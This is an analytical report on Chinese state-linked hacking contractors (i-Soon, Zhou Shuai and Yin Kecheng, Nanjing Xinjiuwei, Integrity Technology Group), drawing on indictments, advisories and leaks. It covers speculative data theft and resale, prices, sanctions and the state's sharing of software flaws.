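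| Type | Date | Target | What prosecutors allege |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioned | December 2016 to September 2017 | New York newspaper opposed to the Communist Party | Police ordered an attack on its website and a list of its readers in China; i-Soon also stole executives' emails |
| Commissioned | February 2017 | Executive of a Hong Kong newspaper | i-Soon stole emails for the MPS and gave them to a Chengdu officer |
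| Commissioned | 2017 to 2019 | Dissident in the United States, and associates | i-Soon repeatedly broke into their accounts for the MPS |
| Commissioned | 2018 | Employee of a second New York newspaper | The MPS used i-Soon's Gmail tool to get into a work account |
| Commissioned | 2018 | Employee of a religious leader living abroad | Shanghai police and i-Soon broke into an account together |
| Commissioned | July 2018 to June 2020 | Texas group promoting religious freedom in China | An MPS officer twice told i-Soon to hack it; no success alleged |
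| Speculative | 2017 | Other employees of the religious leader | i-Soon offered access to several accounts to the MSS and MPS |
| Speculative | April 2022 | India's foreign ministry | Chen sold, or tried to sell, access to the MPS |
| Speculative | July 2022 | New York State Assembly | i-Soon offered stolen emails to several MSS offices |
| Speculative | 2022 to 2023 | Large US religious organisation | i-Soon offered access to mailboxes to the MSS and MPS |
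| Speculative | November to December 2022 | South Korea's foreign ministry | Chen tried to sell access to the MSS |
| Unclear | October 2017 | US Defense Intelligence Agency | Phishing failed |
| Unclear | May 2018 | US Commerce Department and its trade agency | Phishing failed |
| Unclear | June 2018 | Taiwan's foreign ministry | Chen sold access to the MSS |
| Unclear | March 2019 and June 2022 | US-funded news service for Asia | i-Soon stole emails from the service and an affiliate |
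| Unclear | February to April 2020 | US state research university | i-Soon got into at least 21 accounts and copied data |
| Unclear | October 2020 | The Hong Kong newspaper's servers | i-Soon tried to get in |
| Unclear | 2022 | Indonesia's foreign ministry | Chen obtained access to at least one mailbox |

Four of the five speculative cases date from 2022 or later, while the last order in the commissioned cases came in June 2020. This fits the leaked chats, where most dated messages about selling unordered data come from the lean years of 2021 and 2022. But prosecutors chose which incidents to include, so the pattern might not hold for i-Soon's work as a whole. The offers of the religious leader's emails in 2017 also suggest that i-Soon was hacking on speculation well before the pandemic.

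Some of the unclear cases may also have been speculative. In August 2017, Chen and Zhou Weiwei, who ran i-Soon's research centre, listed organisations that had criticised the Communist Party. i-Soon later attacked one of them, the US-funded news service. The two managers may have been choosing targets whose data they expected to sell, or preparing suggestions for a customer who had already asked for them.

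(The indictment is inconsistent about the website attack of December 2016. One passage gives the target as the New York newspaper and another gives it as the news service. There may have been two attacks, or the prosecutors may have made a mistake.)

In the commissioned cases, the police sometimes did part of the work. On 5 May 2017, Wang Liyu, a police officer, gave i-Soon the username and password of the administrator account for the New York newspaper's website. By 9 May the company had emails from the chief editor and a vice president. Prosecutors also say that i-Soon exploited a flaw in the website, so the hackers may not have used the password to get in, but the police already had access to the site. Officers who used i-Soon's Gmail tool themselves could presumably read the mailbox without waiting for i-Soon to deliver anything.

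### Three speculative thefts

i-Soon's employees tried to interest MSS officers in emails from the New York State Assembly by pointing out one that members of a religious organisation banned in China had sent to a representative of the Assembly. The MSS was probably more interested in the senders than in anything the Assembly was doing.

Those people may have been in danger even though prosecutors don't allege that anyone bought the emails. If i-Soon sent the message to several MSS offices as a sample, each office could have read it without paying and perhaps learned who wrote it.

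One target, a large religious organisation with tens of thousands of affiliated churches, had sent missionaries to China. i-Soon broke into its email server before 2022 and again in 2022 or 2023, when it gained access to about 200 email addresses of executives and employees. i-Soon's people offered this access to the MSS and MPS, and at least one of the agencies showed further interest and gave them instructions. The speculative break-in thus became closer to a commission. An investigator who found only the later instructions might have concluded that the agency had ordered the theft from the start.

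In the religious leader's case, i-Soon offered both ministries access to several employees' accounts in 2017, and a year later the Shanghai police were helping it break into another. The indictment doesn't connect the two events, but the offers may have led to the joint operation. i-Soon also obtained the leader's medical records in 2017, but prosecutors don't describe any attempt to sell them.

The FBI's *Beijing Leveraging Freelance Hackers and Information Security Companies to Compromise Computer Networks* (2025), a public notice published the same day, lists US federal and state agencies among the victims whose stolen data i-Soon's people sold to the ministries. The indictment doesn't support this claim. The attacks it describes on federal agencies failed, and it alleges only an attempted sale of emails from the one state legislature it mentions. The FBI may have known of other cases.

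### Failures against two US agencies

In October 2017, i-Soon sent phishing emails to more than 100 accounts at the Defense Intelligence Agency, which gathers military intelligence for the Pentagon. The emails linked to a copy of the agency's sign-in page, where i-Soon planned to collect passwords and use them to read emails and other files. According to the US Department of Justice, the attack failed.

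i-Soon had written rules for phishing, and the first repeated "no batch sending" three times. Identical emails to many people are easier to detect, and a hundred messages to an intelligence agency would seem to break the rule. The indictment doesn't date the rules, so i-Soon may have learned this from its failure.

The attack on the Commerce Department in May 2018 worked in much the same way. It targeted about 63 accounts at the department and its International Trade Administration, which promotes American exports. Prosecutors attribute its failure partly to the trade agency's use of multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code, as well as a password. i-Soon advertised tools that could sometimes get past this protection on Outlook and Gmail, but Liang Guodong, the hacker behind the attack, had left i-Soon by then and may not have had them.

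Nobody outside the case can tell whether an agency ordered either attack. An i-Soon employee later wrote that military and diplomatic material sold well, so the DIA would have been an obvious target for a contractor choosing its own victims, but it would have been just as obvious a target for the MSS.

### Evidence that i-Soon sold the same data twice

The best evidence of resale concerns the managing director of the Hong Kong newspaper. In February 2017, i-Soon broke into the director's email account for the MPS and gave the data to Wang Liyu in Chengdu. In May 2017, i-Soon also gave data from the account to the MSS.

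If this is true, an order from one ministry did not stop i-Soon from supplying the other. After the first delivery, the company must have kept either a copy of the emails or its access to the account.

In the indictment, prosecutors say that i-Soon "provided" the data, but they give no price for either delivery. The MSS may have paid, or i-Soon may have given it the emails to win its business. The police may even have approved of the delivery to the MSS. Prosecutors also do not specify that both agencies received the same emails, so the MSS may have received newer ones from the same mailbox. The case is good evidence that one victim's data could reach two ministries through i-Soon, but not that i-Soon was paid for both deliveries.

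i-Soon may also have reused data from the New York newspaper. Wang Liyu in Chengdu had supplied the administrator's password in May 2017. That September, Sheng Jing in Shenzhen wanted to know who in China had been visiting the newspaper's website. i-Soon already had records of visitors' IP addresses from its earlier breach, so it picked out the Chinese ones and sold the MPS a spreadsheet. A break-in that the Chengdu police had assisted thus gave i-Soon something to sell at an officer's request in another city. Prosecutors don't say whether Chengdu also received the visitors' addresses, so this may have been a new product from old data and not a second sale.

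The religious leader's emails may also have reached more than one bureau. Sheng received information stolen from the leader, according to the indictment, and the Shanghai police took part in the 2018 break-in. It isn't clear whether the two bureaus had any of the same material.

Most of the other cases are offers to several bureaus. A seller may approach many buyers and sell only once, but nothing in the indictment suggests that i-Soon promised its customers exclusive use.

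One fairly clear case among 18 doesn't show that resale was rare. Prosecutors didn't need to prove resale for either charge, and two bureaus that had each bought the same emails would have had little reason to discuss their purchases with each other.

### Access from outside the company

The "close associate" who supplied the Taiwanese mailboxes, whom the indictment doesn't name, also obtained access to a mailbox at India's foreign ministry. Chen Cheng sold, or tried to sell, that access to the MPS in April 2022.

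Much of the value of these mailboxes lay in the letters from Americans. The MSS was particularly interested in the Taiwanese officials' correspondence with the US State Department, and Chen advertised that the Indian mailbox contained information about a US military capability. A contractor that couldn't get into the State Department could still read some of its emails by hacking the people who received them. (The associate also stole emails between the foreign ministries of India and Japan.)

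The South Korean deal shows how little a broker might control. In November and December 2022, Chen tried to get the MSS to buy access to several of the foreign ministry's mailboxes, including one for an office in the United States. The associate had already given Chen samples but didn't regain access to the mailboxes, so neither of them could deliver what Chen was offering.

According to the indictment, Chen had also left i-Soon by then, but it lists Chen among the i-Soon employees who hacked the large religious organisation between 2022 and 2023, so Chen may have left partway through that period. However, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2019/797 concerning restrictive measures against cyber-attacks* (2026) describes Chen as i-Soon's chief operating officer and a legal representative of its Sichuan branch. Chen may have returned or kept a formal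 position after leaving, or the EU may have relied on an old company record.

Liang Guodong's departure is equally hard to date. Liang had left i-Soon by the May 2018 attack on the Commerce Department, but until October of that year i-Soon used a website for hacking that was registered with an email address linked to Liang. The indictment also names Liang among the employees who targeted the dissident between 2017 and 2019.

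If the allegations are right, both people stayed in the business after leaving the company. Any former employee who kept stolen data, contacts or server passwords could go on selling, and a bureau that trusted Chen might not have cared whether Chen still worked for i-Soon. Anyone trying to trace a stolen file would have to investigate former staff as well as the company's computers.

### Yin Kecheng, Zhou Shuai and the data broker's business

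On the same day, a court in Washington unsealed charges against two hackers outside i-Soon, Yin Kecheng and Zhou Shuai. The charges came in two separate indictments, according to NCIS's *Joint Investigation Leads to Indictments of Chinese Nationals for Computer Hacking Campaign* (2025), an announcement by the US Navy's criminal investigators. The investigators began their own inquiry in July 2021, when they learned of a break-in at an aerospace company with defence contracts. They copied the company's servers with its consent.

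The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* of Yin and Zhou has 25 counts, including wire fraud, identity theft and money laundering, and covers June 2018 to November 2020. The American victims include two technology companies that worked for the government, a law firm, a hospital group, a county in Florida and a defence policy think tank. Yin is the main hacker in the case and Zhou the main broker, although prosecutors accuse both of hacking and brokering.

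Zhou sold or brokered data or access from at least eight break-ins. Two of the victims, the think tank and one of the technology companies, were American. The others included foreign ministries, a finance ministry, a large multinational company and a "political and economic union". Prosecutors say that the conspirators discussed prices for stolen data and for access to it, and that Zhou talked about material apparently related to an American attack helicopter.

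The dates suggest that some of this data went unsold for months. Prosecutors date the theft from the technology company to June 2019, but say Zhou brokered its data or access from January 2020 onwards. The hackers may still have been inside the network during those months, or investigators may have no record of earlier sales. For the think tank, the brokering starts seven months before the break-in for which prosecutors charged the two men, so there was probably an earlier break-in.

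The costs could be very low. The money-laundering charge concerns bitcoin payments totaling about $466, which the conspirators made between June and October 2019 to rent servers. Those payments don't cover all their equipment or anyone's time, but i-Soon's lowest price for a single mailbox was more than 20 times that amount. The victims spent millions of dollars repairing the damage.

According to the FBI, Yin told an associate in 2013 that he wanted to "mess with the American military" and hoped to earn enough from stolen data to buy a car.

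Zhou had a better idea of what the state wanted. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions China-based Hacker* reports that in 2020 Zhou seemed to be working from a list of intelligence requirements covering the United States, Russia and Western Europe. The list included phone records, border crossings, and information about public servants, media workers and people in religious research. The Treasury thinks it almost certainly came from China's intelligence services. A broker with such a list knows what kinds of data are wanted but has no order for a particular mailbox. Some of i-Soon's speculative hacking may have worked this way, since its customers also sent it lists of targets.

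Zhou had worked for a time in i-Soon's Strategic Consulting Division and, like Wu Haibo, had belonged to the Green Army in the 1990s. Yin had worked for Zhou's company, Shanghai Heiying. The FBI says that Yin gave Zhou stolen data at least once, and that Zhou sold it in partnership with an i-Soon employee.

The data in that sale passed through at least three people before it reached a customer, and all three could have kept a copy. Yin's hacking also left copies on servers. Prosecutors say data from the think tank and the multinational went to a server associated with Yin's personal account. The group also included a former member of the PLA, and an account linked to that person paid for some of the group's infrastructure. Prosecutors don't say in the indictment who else could open the stolen files.

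Some of the buyers may have had no connection to the Chinese state. The FBI's *Zhou Shuai*, a wanted notice, alleges that only some of the two men's customers had ties to the government or military. The Justice Department, in a statement quoted by The Record, describes contractors casting "a wide net", then selling to others whatever the government didn't want. Neither source identifies these other buyers, and the New York indictment mentions no sale by i-Soon to anyone but the two ministries. If the statement is right, a stolen file might be more likely to spread when the government doesn't want it.

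### Prices and revenue

The US Department of Justice says that i-Soon took in "tens of million dollars" in 2021 and that its executives expected about $75 million by 2025. To earn $20 million, the least that "tens of millions" would normally mean, from mailboxes alone, i-Soon would have had to sell 267 in a year at the top price of $75,000, or 2,000 at $10,000 each.

i-Soon is unlikely to have earned that much just from mailboxes. It could certainly hack enough of them, since it got about 200 from the large religious organisation alone, but selling them was difficult. Those 200 would have cost between $2 million and $15 million at the prices in the indictment, and a government that apparently paid $55,000 for data from an entire Vietnamese ministry would hardly have agreed to that. The indictment's prices were probably for accounts that a bureau particularly wanted, with large collections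 selling at a steep discount or not at all. Software, training and analysis must have made up much of the rest of i-Soon's income.

The revenue figure is doubtful. In the leaked chats, Wu claimed 70 million yuan for 2021, or about $11 million at that year's exchange rate. Prosecutors may have had better records, or someone may have mistaken yuan for dollars, since 70 million yuan is "tens of millions" of yuan. Even to earn $11 million, i-Soon would have needed to sell about 145 mailboxes at the top price, which is a lot for a company whose customers often turned its data down.

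i-Soon did have some standing at the time. In 2021 the Sichuan provincial government named it one of the top 30 information security companies, according to Krebs on Security. But the forecast of $75 million looks like something executives would tell investors. Starting from $11 million, revenue would have had to grow by more than 60% a year for four years.

Both revenue figures are hard to reconcile with the company's losses and late payments to subcontractors. A hundred employees earning 7,000 yuan a month would have cost 8.4 million yuan a year, about an eighth of the revenue Wu claimed for i-Soon. The revenue may have included bills that police bureaus hadn't paid, and i-Soon may have owed much of the money to subcontractors.

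i-Soon could have been short of money even if the prosecutors' figure is correct, since revenue isn't profit and large contracts can bring in cash slowly. But the indictment is weak evidence that hacking on speculation made anyone rich. Prosecutors put a price on successful hacks, and the company also had to pay for all the mailboxes that nobody wanted.

### Rewards and sanctions

On the day of the charges, State Department spokesperson Bruce (2025) announced in *Sanctions On China-Based Hacker And Data Broker* a reward of up to $10 million for information about i-Soon, its employees and the two police officers. The department also offered up to $2 million each for information leading to the arrest or conviction of Yin and Zhou. The Justice Department seized the main web address that i-Soon used for advertising.

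On the same day, the Treasury sanctioned Zhou and Shanghai Heiying, but not i-Soon. It had already sanctioned Yin that January for involvement in a break-in at the Treasury, according to the department's *Treasury Sanctions Company Associated with Salt Typhoon*.

In December 2025, Britain froze any assets i-Soon had there. In a press release, the UK government accused the company of "targeting" more than 80 computer systems. The legal notice, OFSI's *Financial Sanctions Notice* (2025), goes further, accusing i-Soon of gaining unauthorised access to more than 80 foreign government and business networks and of sharing software flaws with other Chinese security companies. The legal standard was only "reasonable grounds to suspect", and the notice doesn't name any of the victims.

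The European Union sanctioned i-Soon, Wu and Chen in March 2026, partly on the grounds that i-Soon "accessed and sold classified information". The Council of the European Union doesn't identify the information, the country it came from or the buyer. It also accuses Wu of directing and encouraging "attempted" attacks on EU members, so it isn't clear how many succeeded. In May 2026 the EU extended its cyber sanctions until 18 May 2027, according to Politis' *EU Targets Hackers Linked to Major Global Cyber Operations* (2026).

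China's embassy in Washington suggested that the American charges were a "smear", and Beijing dismissed the British sanctions as "political manipulation", as Arab News' *Beijing protests ‘political’ UK sanctions on Chinese cyber firms* (2025) reports. Beijing also condemned the EU's sanctions as "unlawful", according to Free Malaysia Today's *China calls latest EU cyber sanctions ‘unlawful’* (2026).

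The sanctions probably did little direct financial harm to i-Soon. Its main customers were Chinese government offices, and none of the three governments has reported freezing any i-Soon property or bank accounts.

### The company and the defendants by the end of 2026

i-Soon was in decline before the charges. In March 2025 Tucker and Kang found from Chinese corporate records that it was still operating but had downsized and moved offices since the leak. Nobody answered the phone numbers in its registration. Mei Danowski wrote that i-Soon's companies were struggling to survive and that Chinese state agencies regarded such a firm as "disposable".

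In March 2026, the EU's sanctions list still gave a Shanghai address for i-Soon and described Wu as the company's chairman. That suggests i-Soon still existed as a legal entity, but it doesn't show how many people worked there or whether they were still hacking. There seems to be no more recent account of its business.

All ten New York defendants, along with Yin and Zhou, were at large when prosecutors announced the charges. By early December 2026 there had been no public report of an arrest or trial in any of the cases. China doesn't extradite its own citizens, so the defendants are unlikely to face trial while they remain there. Prosecutors may therefore never have to produce their evidence for the Hong Kong deliveries or identify the close associate.

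## Other contractors: whether i-Soon was typical of the market

i-Soon was a struggling company with badly paid staff, so its competitors may have worked quite differently. When the BfV studied the leak in 2024, it thought the findings were likely to apply to other companies in the industry as well, but it had little to check this against. Since then, US agencies have described two more contractors in some detail, Nanjing Xinjiuwei and Integrity Technology Group. i-Soon's own files also cover its dealings with several other companies.

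### Competitors, suppliers and investors

i-Soon's best-documented relationship was with Chengdu 404. It bought social media search software from the company, and the two had agreed not to poach each other's staff. After the US charged several of Chengdu 404's people in 2020, i-Soon's founders implied in a chat that they went drinking with many of them, according to Bernsen.

One of Chengdu 404's researchers later sent i-Soon a CV. Bernsen doesn't say whether i-Soon hired the researcher, but concludes that public charges can persuade some people to leave a hacking company, usually for another that does similar work.

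By 2023, i-Soon and Chengdu 404 were in court over a software contract. Bernsen calls it an intellectual property dispute, which is how Chinese courts treat such cases. It isn't clear what the software was for. If it was a hacking tool, Chengdu 404 was confident enough of official approval to let a judge examine the matter.

Qihoo 360, China's largest antivirus company, and CASH Capital invested in i-Soon in 2018, two years after Yongzhou Venture Capital did. Bernsen takes the dates from i-Soon's pitch deck and the investors' names from PitchBook, a database of private investments, but doesn't report how large a stake Qihoo took. The US put Qihoo on a trade blacklist in 2020 because of its ties to the Chinese military.

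Qihoo may also have supplied i-Soon with data about Qihoo's customers. Two senior i-Soon employees wrote in a chat that their company could buy data from Qihoo to match accounts on QQ, a Chinese messaging service, with the hardware addresses of people's devices. i-Soon could then sometimes work out who was behind an account. Bernsen says only that Qihoo "may be" selling this information, formally or informally. The chat is equally consistent with a Qihoo employee selling data on the side.

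NoSugarTech, a Chengdu start-up with money from Qihoo's venture arm, was both a supplier to i-Soon and a competitor. It let i-Soon use a flaw in QQ and charged for each use. Charging per use is odd, since a buyer who has the attack code can normally run it as often as they like. NoSugarTech may have carried out the attack itself or kept the code on its own server, which would have let it keep charging and prevented i-Soon from sharing the code. It also worked on some of i-Soon's contracts and recruited from the same pool of researchers.

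i-Soon's dealings with Qi Anxin were even more mixed. Qi Anxin is a large security company that trades on the Shanghai Stock Exchange, and i-Soon's founders discussed it as a competitor, a source of contracts and a possible investor. i-Soon had relied on its money to pay some departments. Bernsen thinks Qi Anxin won government contracts and used smaller companies to fill the gaps in what it could do itself. The chats support this, but Bernsen cites no signed contract between the two.

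The companies also recruited in the same places. In 2020 i-Soon held a hacking contest, the Anxun Cup, with Chengdu University of Information Technology, which has close links to Chengdu 404. The Sichuan police and the provincial Communist Party's internet office supervised the contest, and i-Soon asked Qi Anxin and one of its subsidiaries to help write some of the puzzles. The 2023 contest was open to all of China and paid prizes of up to 5,000 yuan, nearly a month's pay for i-Soon's lowest-paid technical staff.

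These ties could have allowed stolen data to pass between companies, since a contractor that used a partner's help to finish a job might have had to show the partner the target, the login or the data. But none of the published chats shows i-Soon giving stolen emails to Chengdu 404, NoSugarTech or Qi Anxin. The companies are known to have exchanged tools, software flaws, money and people.

### How the state collects and distributes software flaws

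A flaw in widely used software can be valuable to many contractors at once, because the same attack works on every network that hasn't fixed it. When the software's maker doesn't yet know about a flaw, it is called a zero-day, and customers have no update to protect them. The Chinese government has several ways of collecting flaws and passing them to hackers.

In July 2021 China introduced a rule on reporting software flaws. According to the BfV, companies operating in China must report any flaw they find within 48 hours through set channels, and may not disclose it in any other way. The reports go into several databases, which all the relevant Chinese security agencies can use. Those agencies can therefore learn of a flaw while users are still exposed to it.

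A state testing centre called CNITSEC runs one of these databases, the China National Vulnerability Database (CNNVD). The BfV says the centre makes the database's contents available to hackers who carry out attacks. In 2021 the centre was sending flaws to the MSS's 13th Bureau for review before publishing them, according to *China-Linked Hacking Group QTFY Targets Military and Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, the NSA and US Cyber Command's Cyber National Mission Force (CNMF). The bureau could presumably have held back a flaw it wanted to use.

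i-Soon was one of the database's suppliers. Companies apply to support the CNNVD, which ranks them in three levels by the number and quality of the flaws they submit. i-Soon was at level 3, the lowest. To stay there it had to submit at least five new flaws a year, none of which needed to be critical, and respond to the database's requests for help. These could include support with exploiting a flaw.

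Reporting five ordinary flaws a year is not much for a hacking company. i-Soon probably valued the certificate at least partly as a selling point, and the BfV sees the company's collection of certificates as an attempt to get ahead of competitors. The arrangement could also help those competitors, since a flaw that i-Soon reported might reach another contractor through the state.

The Tianfu Cup, a contest in which entrants attack well-known products using flaws they have discovered, produced flaws of higher quality. In 2021 contestants succeeded 30 times, against targets including Windows 10, Chrome and Apple's iPhone software. That was 40% more successes than at Pwn2Own, the equivalent international contest, that year. The Tianfu Cup's organisers have included Qihoo 360, Qi Anxin and Integrity Technology Group.

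i-Soon's founders believed that the MPS shared the contestants' code with Jiangsu and other "strong provinces", and that one batch had reached the police in Wuxi. A contest entry isn't always ready for use, however. The code may only make a program crash, or the attacker may need to combine several flaws to get any further. According to the chats, city and prefecture police could give such "semi-finished" flaws to companies to complete. Wu Haibo compared the process to a "group writing assignment". A single flaw could thus go from a contestant to the ministry, a province, a city and a contractor, and any of them could keep the code.

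Much of this account rests on two businessmen repeating what their contacts told them. Some outside evidence is consistent with it. Hackers attacking Uyghurs used a flaw that a Tianfu Cup contestant had demonstrated, though they could have found it themselves. According to a 2021 US indictment that Bernsen cites, provincial MSS officers also supplied malware and assessments of flaws to Hainan Xiandun, a front company, for attacks on foreign governments.

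A contractor's skill is harder to judge when the state supplies it with software flaws. A mediocre company could use an excellent flaw provided by its provincial bureau, while a better company in a less favoured province might have to buy one. A shared flaw is also poor evidence that two companies worked together, since both could have received it from the state.

### Nanjing Xinjiuwei and the QTFY platforms

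On 26 August 2026, US authorities seized the web domains behind two hacking platforms, QScan and QTRouter. The US Justice Department's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Platforms* (2026) attributes the platforms to QTFY, a group of hackers who worked for the Nanjing Xinjiuwei Network Technology Company. Xinjiuwei was founded in 2018. Some of QTFY's members had served in the PLA.

The two platforms worked together. QScan searched the internet for poorly protected devices, such as home routers and security cameras, and infected them. QTRouter then passed the hackers' traffic through these devices, so that an attack on an American company could appear to come from an American home. QScan also looked for weaknesses in the networks the hackers wanted to enter. It had a library of more than 200 known attacks, and on one day in 2024 it carried out over two million scanning and testing tasks.

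The MSS and the PLA were the platforms' main users, according to court documents described in *US takes down alleged Chinese hacking tools used against Federal Reserve* (Greig, 2026). Brett Leatherman, an FBI official, said the company "sells stolen data and hacking services" to Chinese military and intelligence agencies. CPO Magazine's *FBI and DOJ Seize PRC-Linked QTFY Hacking Platform* mentions payments from the MSS and says the former PLA members used their connections to win contracts. The FBI says the company also had customers outside the Chinese government but doesn't identify them.

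The FBI, NSA and CNMF name nine organisations with which Xinjiuwei had business relationships as of June 2026. One is Unit 9086, an MSS unit in the southern Chinese region of Guangxi, which also had two contracts with i-Soon in 2019. This is the most direct evidence that i-Soon and a contractor exposed later sold to the same customers. It doesn't show that they competed for the same job, because the known dates are seven years apart.

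Another partner, the MSS's Unit 0718, had also done business with Sichuan Zhixin Ruijie, a company associated with the Salt Typhoon espionage campaign. So contractors sold to several MSS units, which also bought from several contractors. If two companies stole from the same victim, a unit could receive some of the same documents twice.

Xinjiuwei also had a link to the state's supply of software vulnerabilities. One of its partners was the Jilin branch of CNITSEC, the centre that runs China's national vulnerability database (CNNVD). Investigators found that QTRouter's users in Jiangsu, Qingdao, Jilin and Sichuan included QTFY staff and Chinese government personnel, but they didn't say who was in which place, so the users in Jilin may have had no connection to the centre.

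Tenders connect Xinjiuwei's partners to the military. Fujian Ares won, or was a finalist for, at least six projects at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology between 2023 and 2025. Bozhi Security submitted three bids to the university in June 2025, including for work on finding flaws in power systems. Companies like these could have subcontracted military work to Xinjiuwei. The advisory says QTFY's members used their contacts to get subcontracts for attacks on critical infrastructure, but it doesn't tie any of the university's tenders to a particular attack.

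The list of partners doesn't show who bought from whom, or why a hacking company was doing business with an environmental construction office in Hunan. It also contains an obvious copying error, giving the same Chinese name for three different organisations. A partner's inclusion is therefore weak evidence of what it did.

#### What the hackers stole

QTFY's most successful campaign on record took place in May 2024, when its hackers used a flaw in Check Point security equipment to steal data from more than 300 organisations around the world. The victims included American defence contractors, financial institutions and universities.

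Customers are unlikely to have ordered 300 separate break-ins that happened to depend on the same flaw. The hackers probably took what they could while the flaw still worked and sorted through it afterwards. This may have been speculative hacking on a much larger scale than i-Soon's, or a single agency may have asked for a very broad collection. The advisory doesn't say who received the data.

Members of QTFY also took part in freelance networks where hackers bought and sold attack tools and access to victims' systems. Like Zhou Shuai, they could act as brokers for break-ins that others had carried out.

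Universities and research groups were frequent targets. The network company Lumen had followed the group for 18 months, and one of its researchers called the group a "digital quartermaster", according to The Hacker News' *FBI Disrupts China-Linked QTFY Infrastructure Used to Steal Data From U.S. Organizations* (2026). Lumen thought scientists were attractive targets because they collaborate so much. Systems open to outside colleagues also have more accounts for a hacker to try.

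The US Justice Department lists the US Senate among the hackers' victims, but the joint advisory mentions only a scan of the Senate's network in March 2026 and an unsuccessful attempt to get in. An attempt on the Department of Energy also failed in 2018, but in September 2024 the hackers used zero-day attacks at three of its laboratories. The advisory doesn't say what, if anything, they took.

The seizures disabled both QTRouter and Xinjiuwei, because the seized domains were hard-coded into their software and the platforms couldn't work without them. No arrests have been reported, so the company could rebuild the platforms.

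China rejected the American account, Tech Times UK's *Chinese Hacking Platforms Targeted NASA, Hospitals and Power Companies* (2026) reports.

### Integrity Technology Group and its email portal

Integrity Technology Group is much more public than Xinjiuwei and reports to the Shanghai Stock Exchange. Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, said its chairman had openly admitted that the company had for years gathered intelligence and done reconnaissance for Chinese security agencies.

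The company controlled a botnet of more than 200,000 hijacked routers, cameras and other devices, which the FBI disrupted in September 2024. On 8 October 2026, the United States and six other countries published a fuller description of the company's work. *Chinese Government-linked Cyber Threat Actors Combine Automated and Hands-on Hacking Tools* (2026), by the FBI, CISA, NSA and partners, draws on evidence from several FBI investigations. Hackers linked to the company had stolen email from governments, police forces, healthcare systems and religious institutions in Southeast Asia.

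The Hacker News describes a portal where the hackers hosted stolen data for third parties to read, the clearest known case of a Chinese contractor's hackers doing so. Outsiders know of i-Soon's similar service only from sales documents and screenshots.

Neither The Hacker News nor the advisory's summary identifies the third parties. They may have been different Chinese agencies, a single agency with several offices, other contractors or private clients. If two agencies could open the same mailbox, the operator could resell access just by creating another account. But the portal might equally have given each customer a separate set of emails.

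It is also unclear who ran the portal, because the advisory uses one label, "the threat actors", for both the company and the hackers it enables. Integrity might have run the portal itself or supplied tools to a customer who did. The advisory describes the company as making or acquiring hacking tools "for use and sale", so either would fit its business.

On the day the advisory appeared, the US seized domains connected with two of the company's tools, Microscan, which scanned networks for weaknesses, and FishHub, which was for phishing. The Justice Department's *Justice Department and FBI Seize Vulnerability Scanning and Spear Phishing Tools* (2026) says hackers used the tools to scan critical infrastructure and other networks and, in some cases, to break in.

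IANS's *US seizes hacking tools linked to China* (2026) reports that, according to court documents, Integrity developed Microscan to find flaws that its clients could then exploit. A client could therefore start with a list of vulnerable networks and do the hacking itself. Such a list is less valuable than access to the networks, but it costs little to produce and Integrity could easily give it to several clients. Microscan's targets included a power company in South Carolina and airports in Japan and Poland.

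The hackers' methods were fairly basic. They guessed passwords, used free scanning programs and relied on more than 1,300 scripts to test websites for flaws. The advisory lists eight flaws with reference numbers from 2014 to 2023, so the newest was at least three years old when the advisory came out. The agencies thought the use of free tools suggested that the hackers preferred easier targets. Many organisations fail to install updates, so a company that scans enough of them can find a way in without a zero-day.

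In January 2025, after the US Treasury sanctioned Integrity, the company told the Shanghai Stock Exchange that the sanctions had no factual basis. China's foreign ministry said it firmly opposed them. Both statements came well before the advisory described the email portal.

### Comparing the companies

The contractors differ most in how close they are to the state. Hainan Xiandun was a front for the MSS, while i-Soon was a private company that had to look for work. BIETA, a research institute in Beijing, seems to fall in between. Recorded Future (2025) is almost certain that BIETA is affiliated with the MSS and says the institute develops tools for intelligence work, but knows of no hacking by BIETA itself.

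The table compares these organisations. A blank record of victims doesn't mean that there were none.

| Organisation | Known or likely customers | Products and services | Known victims or targets | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| i-Soon | MPS, MSS and PLA offices; private companies | Stolen data, access, hacking tools, analysis and training | Foreign governments, phone companies, dissidents and religious groups | Leaked files and the US Department of Justice indictment |
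| Nanjing Xinjiuwei | MSS and PLA; unnamed customers outside the government | Stolen data, hacking services, a scanner and a network for hiding attacks | More than 300 organisations in one campaign, including US defence contractors and universities | FBI, NSA and CNMF; Greig on court documents |
| Integrity Technology Group | Chinese government agencies; unnamed clients | Scanning and phishing tools, and a botnet; linked hackers ran an email portal | Governments, police, healthcare and religious institutions in Southeast Asia | FBI, CISA, NSA and partners; The Hacker News |
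| BIETA | Almost certainly the MSS | Tools for intelligence officers | None known | Recorded Future |

i-Soon was evidently not the only contractor that sold to more than one buyer. Xinjiuwei served both the intelligence service and the army, and had customers outside the government. Integrity also seems to have had several clients, but the evidence is weaker because they remain unnamed.

There is much less evidence of one company selling the same stolen data twice. The best case is still the Hong Kong newspaper executive's mailbox, which involves i-Soon. Nobody has described a specific file that Xinjiuwei sold to both the MSS and the PLA. Outsiders could read stolen email through Integrity's portal, but this doesn't show that two of them read the same messages.

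Shared tools, such as ShadowPad, appear throughout the market. Users in at least four parts of China connected to QTRouter, and Integrity built its scanner partly for clients. Xinjiuwei and Integrity also exploited the same flaw in Pulse Secure, a remote-access product. The flaw was public knowledge by the time the US agencies published their lists, so this overlap is almost no evidence either way about whether the companies cooperated.

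Many of the services also kept the customer dependent on the supplier. QTRouter needed Xinjiuwei's servers, the email portal needed its operator, and NoSugarTech charged i-Soon for each use of the QQ flaw. Contractors have an obvious reason to prefer this to handing over everything at once, since they can keep charging.

Skill varied widely among contractors. QTFY used zero-days against well-protected American laboratories, while the hackers linked to Integrity relied heavily on old flaws and weak passwords. i-Soon was nearer the lower end. In March 2022 one of its engineers wrote that only four or five people in the department could break into networks, far fewer than the sales presentation implied. Bernsen didn't think i-Soon could have competed in the Tianfu Cup without help.

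A company's size does not indicate its skill or importance. Qi Anxin has thousands of employees, i-Soon had about a hundred, and no reliable figure is available for Xinjiuwei. Small companies could take on demanding work because larger ones subcontracted it to them and because the state supplied some of the software vulnerabilities.

i-Soon may have been unusual in how much it tried to sell. Bernsen notes that a small Western company would struggle to offer more than two or three kinds of service, whereas i-Soon sold everything from training to hacking. Xinjiuwei's known products formed a more compact set, with each one supporting the others. i-Soon's huge catalogue could reflect its need for money as much as the normal habits of the industry.

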